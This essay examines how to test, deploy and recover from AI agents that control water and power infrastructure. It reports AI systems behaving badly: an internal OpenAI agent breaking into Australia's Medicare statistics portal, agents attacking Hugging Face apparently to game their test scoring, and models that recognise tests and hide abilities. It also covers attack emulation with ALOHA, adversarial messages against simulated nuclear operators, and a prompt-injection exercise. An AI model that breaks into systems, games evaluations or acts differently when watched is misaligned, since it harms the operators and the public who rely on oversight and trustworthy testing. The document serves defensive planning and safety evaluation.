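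In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) connected a small language model to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a simulation that uses the real grid's measurements. A separate layer of ordinary software between the two enforced the limits on the agent. The agent could use only approved tools, take a limited number of steps, act only with permission, and report a number only if the grid software had calculated it.

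The agent completed 93.7% of its tasks over 590 runs, and the rules held in every run. They also held in all 1,416 runs of a second study with four models. Without the software layer around it, the same model carried out all 45 actions that should have needed approval. The safety therefore came from that layer, as expected from the case for bounded authority.

But the test doesn't show that human approval works. In three of the failures, the agent proposed an action on one power line when the task called for two. The software correctly held these proposals for approval, but a test program then approved them in place of a human. A real engineer would have had to notice that the second line was missing.

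An agent needs to be tested under attack as well as under normal conditions. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), teams of model-run operators managed a simulated nuclear plant while an attacker sent them misleading messages. The researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against each of four models. Depending on the model, between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions ended with the loss of a critical safety function. The simulator was an abstract, text-based version of a plant, and the models were smaller than the leading ones of the time, so the rates are weak evidence about a real reactor.

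### The test bed and the water plant study

Software can accept a command that real equipment can't handle. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in an experiment by Forescout, Claude made an industrial controller unusable while trying to improve its attack. Operators would rather discover such a problem on a spare controller than on a live one. CISA suggests virtual controllers for faster tests when the physical effects don't matter.

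The test bed should also measure effects on the physical process, because a controller may accept a harmful command without any lasting effect on the plant. *PLCBench* (2026) therefore connects a real controller to a simulated process and checks for sustained physical effects. An operator could use the same setup to test whether an interlock stops a bad command in time.

In summer 2025, researchers ran a test bed study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory that runs a physical and digital model of a water treatment plant for CISA. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for adversary emulation, which means recreating a known attacker's methods to test whether a system's defences would stop them.

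PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes an agent called ALOHA, which combines Claude with ready-made tools for acting on computer networks. A person describes an attack in plain English and tells ALOHA to recreate it. ALOHA assembles the steps, runs them against a copy of the target that is cut off from other networks, and corrects its own errors. People then strengthen the defences, and ALOHA attacks again. In one run, a prepared tool failed to get past a Windows security feature, and Claude switched to another known method by itself.

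The attack on the model water plant had more than 100 steps. According to Anthropic, PNNL estimates that ALOHA reconstructed it in three hours instead of several weeks. AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, reports that ALOHA took about an hour to rebuild the methods in a criminal group's leaked handbook, a task that had taken a person 20 to 30 days.

These savings would help operators, because they could repeat an attack after every change to their defences instead of paying for one reconstruction. PNNL puts the cost of a manual reconstruction in the tens of thousands of dollars. But the weeks of human work are an estimate, and neither organisation describes timing ALOHA against a human team. They also don't report how many attempts failed or how much the plant's defences improved. PNNL's announcement says "defending against" the attack took three hours, but Anthropic's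 narrower claim about reconstruction fits the rest of PNNL's description better.

The study tested Claude as an attacker under supervision, with tools that experts had prepared, so it doesn't show whether Claude could attack a real waterworks alone or whether an agent could run one safely. The test bed itself is more useful to an operator considering an agent to control its pumps, because the agent could be tested there against the same attacks.

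### Shadow mode and the first trial

Live data contains problems that nobody thought to simulate. A technician may clean a sensor without telling the control room, or the vendor's cloud service may stop responding for ten minutes. Shadow mode shows what the agent proposes when these problems occur.

Staff should make their own decision before they see the agent's, or its proposal may influence them. An engineer then reviews the differences, because the agent's choice may have been better. Shadow mode has the same weakness as replay, since each new reading reflects the staff's decisions. To address this, the engineer can run a simulator forward from the point where the decisions differed and estimate what the agent's choice would have done.

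The first trial with real control should take place where mistakes are easiest to correct. The utility might choose a site with a large tank and a second source of water, let the agent start and stop one pump, and run the trial only when an engineer is on duty. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning the plant to its non-AI controls. One sensible threshold is any activation of an interlock, which should count as a failure by the agent even if no customer notices.

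A limited trial can also reveal whether staff who watched the tank closely while the agent only made proposals pay less attention once it controls the pump. Earlier stages can't test this, because the staff still control the pump themselves.

### How many clean decisions are enough?

Even if the agent has made no harmful proposals in shadow mode, its true failure rate could be above zero, because a rare failure may not have happened yet. Operators can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on the rate.

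If each decision has the same probability p of being harmful, and the decisions are independent, the probability of n clean decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean decisions, for example, the limit is about 1%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making 300 clean decisions in a row.

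A pump agent that decides every half hour makes 48 decisions a day, or 17,520 a year. To show that it would average fewer than one harmful decision a year, the utility needs a limit below 1 in 17,520. That takes 3 × 17,520 = 52,560 clean decisions, or three years in shadow mode.

| Time in shadow mode | Clean decisions | Harmful decisions per year that the record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,440 | About 37 |
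| 6 months | 8,760 | 6 |
| 1 year | 17,520 | 3 |
| 3 years | 52,560 | 1 |

By the same calculation, the best agents in *RestoreBench*, which succeeded in all 46 cases, could still have a failure rate of about 6%. Mylonas and colleagues apply the formula to their four rules and find that 1,416 runs without a violation support a compliance rate of at least 99.79%. For an agent that makes 17,520 decisions a year, the remaining 0.21% would allow about 37 violations. Ordinary software enforces those rules, so engineers can also inspect its code, but they have no comparable way to check a language model.

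If the engineer finds one harmful proposal, the utility needs more decisions to support the same claim, about 83,000 in total, which takes four years and nine months. If the vendor then changes the agent to correct the fault, the count should start again because the earlier record belongs to a different system.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful proposal. If they miss half, the limit doubles, because the record is then equivalent to one with half as many decisions. Reviewing 52,560 proposals at one minute each takes 876 hours, so a small utility would probably have to let software select the doubtful ones for review, and the software might miss some.

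### Why even three clean years may not be enough

AI models change faster than this evidence accumulates. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, no version makes more than 8,760 decisions, and the utility can't rule out six harmful decisions a year. Some of the old evidence may still be relevant if the versions are similar, but it's hard to know how much.

A new version of a model could fail in a situation that the old one handled well, even if their average scores are the same. In the nuclear control room test, Lee and colleagues found that four models had similar overall failure rates but failed in different sessions. At least one model failed in 50 of the 149 attack sessions, but all four never failed in the same one. The effect of a safeguard also differed between models. In the same setting, adding a safety adviser, an extra agent that ran on the same model as the rest of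 its team, helped one model's team and appeared to harm another's, although that comparison came from a single configuration. The four models came from different companies, so two versions of one model may have more in common.

The plant's operating conditions also change. A new housing estate raises the morning demand, a pump wears out, or the electricity company changes its prices. CISA warns that models can become less accurate as conditions diverge from their training data. For example, an agent's good performance over three wet years is weak evidence of how it would handle a drought.

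The decisions aren't independent either. During a heatwave, the agent may see nearly the same situation 48 times a day and make the same mistake each time. If the fault is triggered by a kind of heatwave that happens once a summer, three years provide only three independent trials. For n = 3 the exact formula gives a limit of 63%, so the agent could fail in more than half of such heatwaves and still have a clean record after three years.

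For the same reason, the utility can't speed up the test by having the agent decide more often. An agent that decides every minute would collect 52,560 clean decisions in about five weeks. But it would also make 525,600 decisions a year, so that record would still be consistent with 30 harmful ones a year.

Utilities can save time by pooling their results. Ten utilities that run the same version of an agent for the same task could collect 52,560 decisions in less than four months. The plants would need to be similar, and four months in one region would still cover only part of the year.

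### How interlocks and stress tests reduce the burden

With an interlock, the agent can be much less reliable. Suppose a float switch restarts the pumps 99 out of 100 times that the agent wrongly leaves them off. The agent could then make 100 such mistakes a year, and the switch would miss only one on average. The utility has to show a failure rate below about 1 in 175 decisions, which takes 526 decisions without a mistake, or 11 days.

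Eleven days would still be a poor trial, because they might all be mild and dry. But the comparison with three years shows how much an independent device can contribute. The utility also needs evidence for the 99% figure, which would take about 300 clean tests of switches of that type. Engineers can run those tests in a workshop, and the results stay valid when the vendor changes the model. The calculation doesn't hold if the switch tends to fail in the same conditions as the agent, or if the agent can cause harm that the switch doesn't cover.

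Stress tests also help by producing rare situations on purpose. Suppose a level sensor sticks ten times a year. To expect fewer than one harmful decision a year from this cause, the utility must show that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10 of these cases, which takes about 30 trials without a failure. In shadow mode, the utility would have to wait three years for 30 stuck sensors. A simulator can produce them in an afternoon, and the utility can repeat the test for each new version of the model.

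The 30 trials should vary the sensor, the tank level, the time of day and any other simultaneous fault. Running one scenario 30 times mostly measures the randomness in the model's answers. Mylonas and colleagues similarly say of their own results that repeated runs of related tasks are not independent samples of live operation.

Stress tests in the simulator can cover only the dangers that someone has listed, so shadow mode is still needed to discover others. Each surprise in shadow mode can then become a new stress test. The amount of evidence needed is a further reason to keep the agent out of chemical dosing.

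### When a model recognises the test

These calculations all assume that the agent behaves the same way in the plant as it does in a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors, calls behaviour that undermines human control a major practical challenge for safety testing. For example, a model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may hide dangerous abilities or unwanted goals until the test is over.

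A model may be more careful when it recognizes a test, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. It could recognize a simulator from perfectly smooth sensor readings, a tank called "Tank 1", or five emergencies in an hour. If the model checks its work twice in the simulator but only once in the plant, the test will underestimate its failure rate. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a live plant for an exercise, because it may then try actions it would otherwise avoid.

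More trials don't solve the problem of an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Even 50,000 clean decisions in an obvious simulator would reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly interested in how their test was scored, which suggests that they knew they were being tested. It is unknown how often a pump-scheduling agent would act differently because it recognised a test.

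Operators can make a test harder to distinguish from live operation by using real recorded data with its gaps and errors, keeping the same screens and instructions at every stage, and spreading the staged faults over weeks. They can also run the same scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and compare the agent's decisions. Shadow mode is more convincing than a simulator because the data is live, but an agent might still notice that the tank never responds to its proposals.

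The best protection is to depend less on the agent's good behaviour. A float switch works the same way even if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. The utility should also treat the first months of real control as part of the test, and compare the agent's decisions with those it made in shadow mode. If the agent becomes bolder once its commands take effect, the utility should take control away from the agent and find out why.

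### What developers and operators need to exchange

Thapa and colleagues describe a mismatch between research and practice. Researchers often test offline, in controlled conditions, with models they can inspect. Operators run their plants continuously, have few opportunities for testing, and buy models they can't inspect. Each side therefore has something the other needs for a useful test.

The operator can supply realistic plant data. An AI developer needs the raw readings, including missing values and faulty sensors, the alarms, and a record of what staff did and why. If the operator tidies the data first, the test will leave out the conditions most likely to confuse the agent. The operator should also include near-misses and any unwritten limits, such as the tank level that staff want by 6:00.

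Plant data is sensitive, and CISA advises operators not to expose live production data in test systems. An operator can change names and dates, remove maps and passwords, and share only data about the part of the plant that the agent will deal with. Developers can also use artificial data, as *PowerBench* does, because operators restrict access to real data. Artificial data is useful for comparing models, but it won't include faults specific to one plant, such as a sensor that sticks in cold weather.

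The developer can give the operator access to a version of the model that stays the same throughout the test, with enough computing power for thousands of runs. It can also disclose known failures. For example, if the developer has seen the model lose track of numerical limits in long sessions, the operator should test it over a full 12-hour shift instead of a series of 10-minute tasks. CISA recommends that vendors tell operators about any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator also needs to know whether the model tends to recognise when it is being tested, and which cues reveal the test.

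The Singapore Consensus divides the work in a similar way. The company that builds the agent provides test environments and scoring methods. The organisation that deploys it decides how much autonomy it may have and under what conditions. Independent evaluators then check in realistic settings that the agent meets those conditions. The Consensus also treats approval as something to renew while the agent operates, which is useful because models and plants change.

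### A national laboratory as host

An operator may not want to send its plant data to an AI company, and an AI company may not want to reveal a model's weaknesses to every customer. A national laboratory can receive both kinds of information under separate confidentiality agreements. It can run the tests, tell the operator where the agent's decisions were unsafe, and send the developer examples of the failures without identifying the plant.

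PNNL already has much of what this would require. It has model facilities for a dam, a seaport, a water treatment plant and a wastewater plant, and it's one of two national laboratories that manage such facilities for CISA. It also has experience training operators' staff. According to PNNL (2024), professionals from several industries trained there against simulated cyberattacks on scale models, in four sessions that year with a fifth planned. In the water plant study, Anthropic provided access to Claude, and PNNL provided the facilities and expertise. Anthropic concluded that neither could have done the work alone.

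A test of a pump agent could build on that arrangement. The utility would give PNNL a year of readings and a list of its worst days. The laboratory would adjust its model plant to resemble the utility's, replay the data, stage faults such as stuck sensors, and use ALOHA to attack the agent. The utility's control-room staff would judge the agent's proposals, since they know which ones would cause trouble in their town. If the vendor later changed the model, the laboratory could repeat the tests and compare the results.

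If the model runs on the developer's servers, every reading the agent receives leaves the laboratory. Either the developer would have to trust the laboratory with the model's weights and install it there, or the utility would have to accept that the developer receives disguised data. An open-weight model avoids this problem.

A laboratory can't test every combination of agent and plant in the country, so it would help most by testing common arrangements, such as one vendor's pump agent with one widely used controller, and sharing the results with every utility that uses them. A small waterworks could then begin with shadow mode and a few checks of its own equipment. It would still have to test whatever the laboratory couldn't reproduce, such as its old valves or the way its night shift works.

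## How do operators prepare for agents that fail or attack?

Tests can make a harmful failure unlikely but can't rule one out, and they don't cover agents that belong to somebody else. An operator therefore also needs a plan for when an agent causes harm, a way to keep the service running without it, and working contacts at the companies that can stop it.

### An incident plan for a waterworks

The plan below has eight steps, some of which overlap. For example, if a tank is emptying, the engineer should restart the pumps before finding out who stopped them.

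| Step | What the waterworks does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Alarms on the tank level and on unusual commands alert the duty engineer | The alarm relies on the same faulty sensor as the agent |
| Establish whether an agent is involved | The engineer compares the command records with the register of agents and with what staff did | An intruder is using the agent's login |
| Cut its access | The engineer withdraws its right to send commands, then its network connection | The pumps stay in whatever state the agent left them |
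| Fall back | Ordinary level control takes over, or staff run the pumps by hand | The ordinary controls are faulty too |
| Preserve logs | Staff copy the commands, instructions, model version and the agent's memory | Somebody restarts the agent and erases its memory |
| Notify | The manager calls the vendor, the AI developer, the authorities and the sector's ISAC | Everyone waits until the facts are complete |
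| Restore | The agent returns with permission to read data only | The cause is still present |
| Learn | Staff trace the causes and share them with other utilities | The review blames one component and stops |

Detection is a weak point. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. He runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against other records. If the agent reports that it has started pump 2 but the pump's meter shows no current, someone should inspect the pump in person.

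It can be hard to tell whether an agent is responsible. Someone who steals an agent's login leaves records that look legitimate, and an outside agent may look just like a person with hacking tools. Blocking the account is the right response either way, so the engineer doesn't need to be certain. A sensible rule is to spend ten minutes on the question and then cut off every agent that could have sent the commands. The answer matters more later, when the utility has to decide whom to call and whether other customers of the same vendor are in danger.

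Staff should pause an agent and copy its memory before shutting it down, if the plant can tolerate the delay. The Directorate also advises operators to run agents where they can't write to the logs, and to hold any request to delete records until a person approves it.

Before the agent goes back into service, staff need to check everything it wrote, including schedules, repair tickets and notes that other software reads. A backup made after the trouble began may restore the fault. For the final step, the Directorate recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method that looks for causes in how people, software and equipment work together. A review of an empty tank might find problems that replacing the model would not fix, such as an ambiguous instruction, a late alarm and a vendor who was never told how much water the town needs by morning.

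### Why cutting off an agent can interrupt the service

Suppose an agent has stopped the pumps for the evening because electricity is expensive. At 20:00 the utility learns of a problem with the model and withdraws the agent's access. The pump controller keeps applying the last command it received, so the pumps stay off. With 1,000 cubic metres in the tank and the town using 150 an hour, the tank falls to its firefighting reserve of 600 at 22:40. The agent's plan may have been sound, but the utility caused the shortage by withdrawing access while the pumps were off.

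The remedy is a simple rule in the controller. The agent sends a signal every minute, and if none arrives for five minutes, the controller ignores the agent and starts the pumps whenever the tank falls below 900 cubic metres. The utility can test this every month by disconnecting the agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. A stopped agent is usually harmless in an office, but in a plant, engineers have to decide what each device should do when the agent stops, because one pump may need to keep running while another has to switch off.

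An agent might lose its access partway through a job, such as after closing two of the five valves needed to isolate a burst main. Every intermediate state therefore has to be safe, and a separate system should record which valves have moved so that a person can finish the job or reverse it.

Disconnecting many agents at once could disrupt other infrastructure. Suppose a developer withdraws a faulty model, and 300 utilities whose agents had postponed pumping until midnight all start their pumps at 19:00. At 1 megawatt each, they add 300 megawatts to the evening peak. Each controller could wait a random time before starting, if its tanks allow it, and the grid company would want a warning. A compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, which has support in both American parties, would have the same problem. Experts have questioned whether anyone could switch off all AI systems, according to *AI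 companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan.

### Weeks without outside connections

CISA launched the CI Fortify initiative in May 2026, asking operators to plan for a conflict in which attackers already have some access to their operational technology (OT) and outside help is unavailable. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift in How the U.S. Government* (2026) reports that operators should be able to disconnect from outside networks and still run safely for "weeks to months". The aim is to keep supplying customers rather than shut down as a precaution.

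CI Fortify matters for agents, though it isn't specifically about them. An agent whose model runs in a distant data centre stops working as soon as the operator disconnects, so an isolation plan has to work without it. CISA also warns that some systems need to contact a licensing server before they will run again, so an operator should ask its vendors which products would not restart while disconnected.

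An isolated operator may not be able to serve everyone. TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative* reports that CISA advises operators to identify their critical customers and set a target for what those customers must receive. A waterworks might promise full pressure to the hospital and a few hours of supply a day to everyone else. *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) describes a July guide from CISA and allied agencies that recommends building dedicated isolation points into OT. At a small plant, this could be one labelled connection between the office and the pumps that the night engineer knows how to unplug.

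Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, objects that intruders often enter through trusted connections well before a crisis, so "isolation on its own is not enough" (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*). He is right that isolation doesn't remove malware already on a controller, but it does stop an attacker or an outside agent from sending further commands, which gives staff time to replace the controller.

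MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that CISA specialist Matthew Rogers stressed practice in September: "If you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work." He suggested starting small, for instance by checking whether employees can reach one another by backup methods during an outage.

### What running a plant by hand requires

When an agent fails, the easiest fallback is ordinary automation, such as a float switch, because it needs no staff. Operators need a manual fallback for the worse case, in which they can't trust the controllers either.

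Staffing is the hardest limit. Suppose a utility has 12 pumping stations, and each needs a visit every four hours that takes half an hour, including the drive. That is six hours of work every four hours, so two people must be on duty at all times. Covering two posts for all 168 hours of a week takes more than eight people working 40 hours each. A utility with three employees could manage for a day or two, but not for the weeks that CI Fortify envisages. It would need an agreement with neighbouring utilities, retired staff willing to return, or a plan to run fewer stations.

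Those people also need equipment that works without the network. Each station should have a gauge they can read on the spot and a way to start the pump from its own panel. A spare controller, loaded with the last working program and stored unplugged, can replace one that an attacker has disabled. Operators should stock parts that take months to arrive before parts that a local shop sells.

Each station should have a paper folder, because the office network may be down as well. The folder should contain valve maps, phone numbers, the starting sequence and the tank level the town needs at each hour. Somebody has to print new pages whenever the plant changes. If an agent has been adjusting the schedule for a year, the pages also need to describe how the plant runs now, because last year's routine may no longer suit the plant.

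### Do operators lose the skill?

CISA and its partner agencies warn that "heavy reliance on AI may cause OT personnel to lose manual skills" they would need when the AI fails. CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure* quotes the warning and adds that many power and water operators are already losing experienced workers to retirement.

Research on other automated work gives the warning some support. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They could still handle the controls fairly well, but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied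 four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

The Polish study was not a controlled experiment, so something else may have contributed to the fall, and neither study involved a control room. But the pilots' results suggest what operators should practise. An engineer who has not started a pump by hand for two years can probably follow the instructions in the folder. It is harder to work out from a few gauges that a sensor is wrong, and engineers lose daily practice at this when an agent normally interprets the readings. Drills should therefore require the engineer to find the fault without being told what it is.

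Drills take a modest amount of staff time. If five engineers each run the plant without the agent for one shift every three months, the drills take up 20 shifts a year. The agencies also want staff to check AI advice against other sensors and their own observations, which maintains some of their skill between drills.

### When AI and infrastructure depend on each other

In *Load-Bearing*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) also worry about a shrinking workforce. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. The paper draws on a year of research into AI and critical infrastructure, and on established practice for adding new technology to critical systems.

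Critical infrastructure and AI increasingly depend on each other. Operators use AI to manage power grids, transport and communications, while AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid company relies on an agent to plan the order in which it restores power after a blackout. If the agent's data centre, or the telephone exchange that connects it, has also lost power, the company can't get the plan until power is restored there. Backup generators help only until their fuel runs out. The company should therefore keep a restoration plan that works without the agent, and ask the vendor where the model runs and which grid supplies it.

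In an earlier essay, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky called for mapping, strengthening and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on, so that the failure of one component doesn't bring down the rest. An operator could run a basic stress test by disconnecting the cloud service for a day and recording which functions stop.

Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to governments, companies and non-governmental bodies, and urge them to act now. They argue that fixing problems will be difficult and prohibitively expensive once AI is deeply embedded in infrastructure. As a precedent, they cite the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

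The claim is plausible for physical equipment, although the precedent is an analogy and doesn't show how much delay would cost. A manual switch costs little to include in the specification of a new pumping station, but adding one ten years later requires a scheduled outage, and the engineers who know how to use it may have retired. The argument is weaker for tools that monitor a particular kind of agent, because the agents may change completely within two years. An operator with a limited budget should start with measures that will remain useful whatever model comes next, such as isolation points, local gauges, separate log storage and trained staff.

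Two other 2026 publications reach similar conclusions. Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound over time, because AI accidents will recur and the best-prepared countries and firms will lose less in each one. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argues that operational resilience should become a central aim of American AI security policy. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

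### The Medicare breach and the 88 days that followed

An agent's owner may discover a breach before the victim does, as happened to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the agency's Medicare statistics portal. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of documents tabled in parliament.

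OpenAI's security team reviewed past agent activity after the Hugging Face intrusion and had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began checking the weakness on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and took the portal offline at 18:00 that day.

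The portal was exposed for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record what its agent had done, and then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The agency's own handling took between five and six days.

The harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and the government found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The agency initially rated the incident as low-impact. But the same delays could have been serious if the agent had gained access to a waterworks' controls.

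OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

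A developer can call an operator before it has finished checking, give its level of confidence in the first message, and let the operator decide what to do. There is a reasonable case for checking first, since a false alarm could lead an operator to shut down a service for nothing, and operators will stop reacting to a developer that sends too many. But even a month of checking does not guarantee a complete account. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas OpenAI's later statement on its Australian incidents listed credentials among the items its models had retrieved, according to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

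### What an emergency contact arrangement needs

A notice clause in a contract would not have helped Services Australia, which was the agent's target and not the vendor's customer. An emergency arrangement therefore has to cover organisations that have never dealt with the developer. The terms in the table come from the Medicare case, but the times are suggestions.

| What happened | What the arrangement needs |
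|---|---|
| The email waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox | A phone number with staff day and night; if nobody answers within 30 minutes, the developer calls the national cyber agency |
| OpenAI took at least 29 days to check the facts | A first call within 24 hours of a credible suspicion, which separates facts from guesses and gives a time for the next update |
| Staff needed until the fifth day to confirm the weakness | Times, network addresses and commands in the first message, so that staff can search their own records |
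| The Australian Signals Directorate heard on the fifth day, and the country's AI Safety Institute on the ninth | A copy to the national authorities at the same moment |
| On 17 September, officials scheduled a call with OpenAI's security team for five days later | A technical contact at the developer who can join a call within an hour |
| Officials worried that OpenAI would publish first, and wanted a veto | Advance agreement on publicity, which must never delay a warning to others at risk |

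The operator also has to verify that the caller is genuine. An attacker could pose as a developer's security team and persuade a utility to disconnect its pumps. The engineer who answers should hang up and call back on a number the utility already has.

Operators also need a way to contact AI developers. A utility that sees strange commands from an unknown address doesn't know which company's agent is responsible, if any. It could send the address and time to its ISAC, which would ask every major developer whether the activity was theirs and whether they could stop it. Hugging Face would have benefited from such a service in July.

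No developer can keep a current phone number for every American water system. The ISAC or the national cyber agency could keep a directory of these numbers, and a developer would then need only a few numbers per country. Attackers would want the directory, so few people should have access to it. Someone should also call each number without warning a few times a year, because people change jobs.

OpenAI says it wants to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to such incidents (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). The government is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI told the hearing it would welcome.

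### Agreeing on the response in advance

A phone call achieves little if the people who answer have not decided what they would do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds this weakness in the safety policies of leading AI developers. The policies concentrate on prevention, through tests of dangerous abilities, conditions for release and limits on use. Their triggers, such as an ability that obliges the developer to add safeguards, are internal and deal with one type of danger at a time. A cyberattack that also disabled the safety systems of a biological laboratory would not fit neatly under any of them. The developer, the operator and the government would have to work out one another's intentions during the crisis.

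Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. A developer that slows its work or keeps emergency staff on standby pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, people who would all have gained from cooperating invested too little when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was.

Other fields have partly solved the problem. International health rules require countries to report outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for rating accidents, so people don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators and agencies would file plans stating what they will do in each scenario and what resources they have set aside. The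 authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

Suppose a test agent enters a water utility's network. The developer has filed a plan to stop the agent and call the utility within 24 hours. The utility has filed a plan to disconnect the affected system within an hour of a call. The cloud provider plans to delete the agent's records after seven days. Comparing these plans before an incident shows that the evidence could be deleted before investigators ask for it, so the provider can change its rule in time.

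Mengesha suggests that companies with better plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act on their own triggers.

Mengesha concedes that nobody could force participants to keep their word in a crisis, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, especially when institutions have to learn by using it. Because rival companies and governments also have reasons to hide their abilities and weaknesses, Mengesha proposes starting within one country or sector, restricting access to sensitive plans, and using compatible procedures so that separate registries can connect later.

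The paper acknowledges that a registry's scenarios might be wrong, that participants might mistake a filed plan for real preparation, and that companies or agencies might use the process to serve their own interests. Mistaking a plan for preparation seems the most serious risk, because the proposed rewards depend partly on how good a plan looks. An authority could reduce this risk by rewarding performance in exercises instead. Small utilities would also need a standard plan from their sector's ISAC, since few could write a dozen of their own.

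Nobody has tried the registry, so there is no direct evidence that it would help. The Medicare case suggests that even a small version would. If OpenAI and the Australian government had exchanged a single page on what each would do after a breach, somebody would probably have realized that the notice was going to a public inbox.

### What joint exercises have tested

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a simulated emergency without touching live systems. CISA led the first US federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, at a Microsoft site in Virginia. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours practising how to share information about an incident involving an AI-enabled system. Their work contributed to a playbook on how government,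 AI companies and operators should cooperate. The announcement covered the aims of the exercise but not how well the participants did.

AI developers have also joined military exercises. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* reports that the participants looked for existing AI tools that could help, and that the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points for improvement. The exercise concerned the Army's own networks, so it offers little guidance on how a developer and a utility would work together.

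In a July exercise, members of Congress faced an AI agent that attacked freight railways, ports and utilities during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. They had to decide which networks to defend first and how closely to work with private operators. The last stage was a prompt injection, EIN Presswire reports. The staged decisions are a good model for operators, but the players were politicians, not the staff who would restart equipment after an attack.

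The electricity industry has a larger exercise, GridEx, which its ISAC has organised every two years since 2011. North American utilities use it to practise responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks. The next GridEx, due in 2027, would be a good place to add a faulty agent to the scenario and invite its developer to take part.

AI companies also hold private exercises. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which it does not consider inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Ya Libnan, much of the industry's planning concerns the political reaction to a disaster and focuses on educating members of Congress. Such planning does not prepare infrastructure operators. Exame's *E se a IA sair do controle?* (2026) notes that written procedures don't prove a company's safeguards will work in an emergency.

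CISA is preparing tabletop exercises for operators on isolation and recovery. In October its acting director said the exercises were about to launch but gave no date (MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*).

### An exercise for one utility

A useful joint exercise can be small. In this example, the utility sends its night engineer, a field crew and a manager. The vendor and the AI developer each send whoever is on call that night, and the ISAC and the national cyber agency send one person each. A controller simulates the tank and tells the players only what they would see in reality. The players make real phone calls without involving the plant.

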